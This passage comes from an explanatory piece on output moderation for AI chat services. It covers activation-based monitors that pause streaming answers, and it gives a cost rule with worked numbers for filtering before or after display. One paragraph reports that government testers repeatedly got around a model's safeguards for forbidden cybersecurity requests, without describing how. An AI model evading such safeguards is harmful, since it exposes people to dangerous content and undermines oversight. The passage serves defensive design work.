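A more selective design starts every answer normally and pauses only those that begin to look dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a system for the two larger models in that family. Classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream for a separate check, then resumes the answer if it is harmless or ends it if it is harmful.

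This approach applies the two-stage cascade while the answer is appearing on the reader's screen, pausing it for the second check only if the first finds something suspicious. If 5% of answers paused for three seconds each, the average wait would be 0.15 seconds, compared with three seconds if every answer were held for the second check. But a pause can't recall text that has already been sent, and an answer the first check doesn't flag is never paused.

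On deliberately difficult test sets, OpenAI's layered monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. Determined attackers did better than those figures suggest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body given unusual access to the safeguards, found ways around them that worked for many forbidden cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the reported methods, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

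Timing can also vary by subject. Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026) presents a detector that reads the model's activations and scores each category of risk separately, with its own threshold. The app can choose to report flagged text, interrupt the answer or steer it elsewhere, so a service could log mild insults but stop weapons instructions immediately. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the detector added 0.82% to 2.26% to the total running time, so scoring every answer takes little extra time.

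### A rule for choosing

The following rule is an illustration of how the considerations fit together, not a formula that any company is known to use. Check first when

q · H · (1 − u) > D

- q is the share of all answers that are harmful and that the filter catches.
- H is the harm done by showing one of them.
- u is the fraction of that harm that removal undoes.
- D is the cost of the delay for one answer, in the same units as H.

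Checking first imposes a burden D on every answer. Showing first avoids that burden, but on a share q of answers the reader sees something harmful, and harm of H(1 − u) remains after removal. Harmful answers that the filter misses do equal damage either way, so they don't affect the choice.

Let D be 1, so that the unit of harm is one reader's wait, and let q be 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000. Suppose song lyrics and encouragement of self-harm are equally harmful if they stay up, with H at 10,000 for both. Quick removal might undo 90% of the harm from the lyrics but only 5% of the harm from encouraging self-harm.

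| | u | q · H · (1 − u) | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily reversed | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 | Show first |
| Barely reversible | 0.05 | 4.75 | 1 | Check first |

The values of H and u are invented. In reality, encouragement of self-harm is also far worse than a misplaced lyric, which would widen the difference.

Dividing both sides by q makes the rule easier to use. At q = 0.0005, the service should check answers before showing them if the lasting harm from one bad answer is worse than making 2,000 people wait.

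The chosen q is plausible. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had its largest model answer a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. From this, OpenAI forecast that about 0.07% of answers would contain forbidden sexual content, 0.02% would respond badly on mental health and 0.0086% would break the harassment policy. These are rates before any filtering, so q would be somewhat lower. At the harassment rate, stopping one answer would have to be worth about 11,600 waits, even if the filter caught every violation.

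The mixed designs are attractive because they raise q. Suppose a first classifier flags 5% of answers, including all the harmful ones the filter would catch. Among the flagged answers, q is then 0.01 instead of 0.0005, so the service weighs each harmful answer against 100 waits rather than 2,000. Delaying answers only for the accounts that most often ask for forbidden material also raises q.

D can change as well. A fast filter with small chunks may delay the first words by only a quarter of a second. If that delay is a tenth as bad as the longer wait, D falls to 0.1 and, under the rule, checking first is better even for the song lyrics.

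### If one filter is more accurate

The rule assumes that the same filter would catch the same answers at either time. A late filter may do better because it can take longer and read the whole answer. Let q₁ be the share of answers caught by the filter that runs before display, and q₂ the share caught by the one that runs afterwards. Blocking in advance prevents harm of q₁ · H per answer. Removal undoes q₂ · u · H. The service should therefore check first when

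H · (q₁ − u · q₂) > D

Suppose the late filter still catches 0.0005 of all answers but the early one catches only 0.0004. For the lyrics, the left side is 10,000 × (0.0004 − 0.00045), or −0.5. Showing first would now be better even if the delay did no harm, because the late filter's extra catches outweigh the harm that removal fails to undo. For self-harm, the left side is 3.75, so checking first is still clearly better. When removal undoes nothing, u is 0 and the late filter's accuracy makes no difference.

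A service can run both filters, the fast one before display and the slow one afterwards. If the slow filter catches everything that the fast one does, the question becomes whether the fast filter is worth adding, and the answer takes the original form:

q₁ · H · (1 − u) > D

This gives 0.4 for the lyrics, so the fast filter isn't worth the wait. It gives 3.8 for self-harm, so the service should use both.

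False alarms can also change the result, since a filter that checks fragments may block more harmless answers. If it wrongly blocked an extra 5% and each mistake was as bad as 20 waits, that would add 1 to the right-hand side and double the benefit needed to justify the filter. Filtering for self-harm would still pass the test, but filtering for a milder harm might not.

The rule adds up burdens that fall on different people. Everyone who uses the product bears a small part of D, while H may fall on one person who never used it, such as the bank customer whose address leaked. A company might reasonably refuse to trade one against the other, and the law may forbid it from doing so.

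### How this compares with Microsoft's advice

Most of the conditions in Microsoft's advice on choosing a mode correspond to a term in the rule, though the advice gives no numbers. Microsoft recommends checking first when a product needs maximum safety and compliance, which suggests a high H, or when the app can't remove text afterwards, which makes u zero. It recommends the asynchronous filter when speed is critical, which makes D high, and when the app can remove text and has other safety controls. Those controls should leave fewer harmful answers for the filter to catch, which lowers q.

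The rule and Microsoft's advice differ over what removal achieves. Microsoft asks whether the app can take text down, but even an app that deletes text reliably has a u close to zero if the text gives a violent former partner someone's address. One of Microsoft's examples of a suitable product for late filtering is an internal development tool, but its suitability depends on whether the tool runs the code it generates. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion that is only displayed, but if the tool runs code as soon as the model has written it, the filter may flag the code only after it has deleted files.

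Microsoft's examples also classify whole products, but the harms differ between subjects within one product. The same writing assistant may reproduce a copyrighted lyric and respond to a suicidal user. Developers set the filter's mode for each deployment, meaning each configured copy of a model, so they could keep one deployment in each mode and send sensitive conversations to the one that checks text before showing it. They would have to identify those conversations from the request, before the model answered. By contrast, AI SDK's suggestion to use the asynchronous filter as a fix for slow streaming is based only on D.
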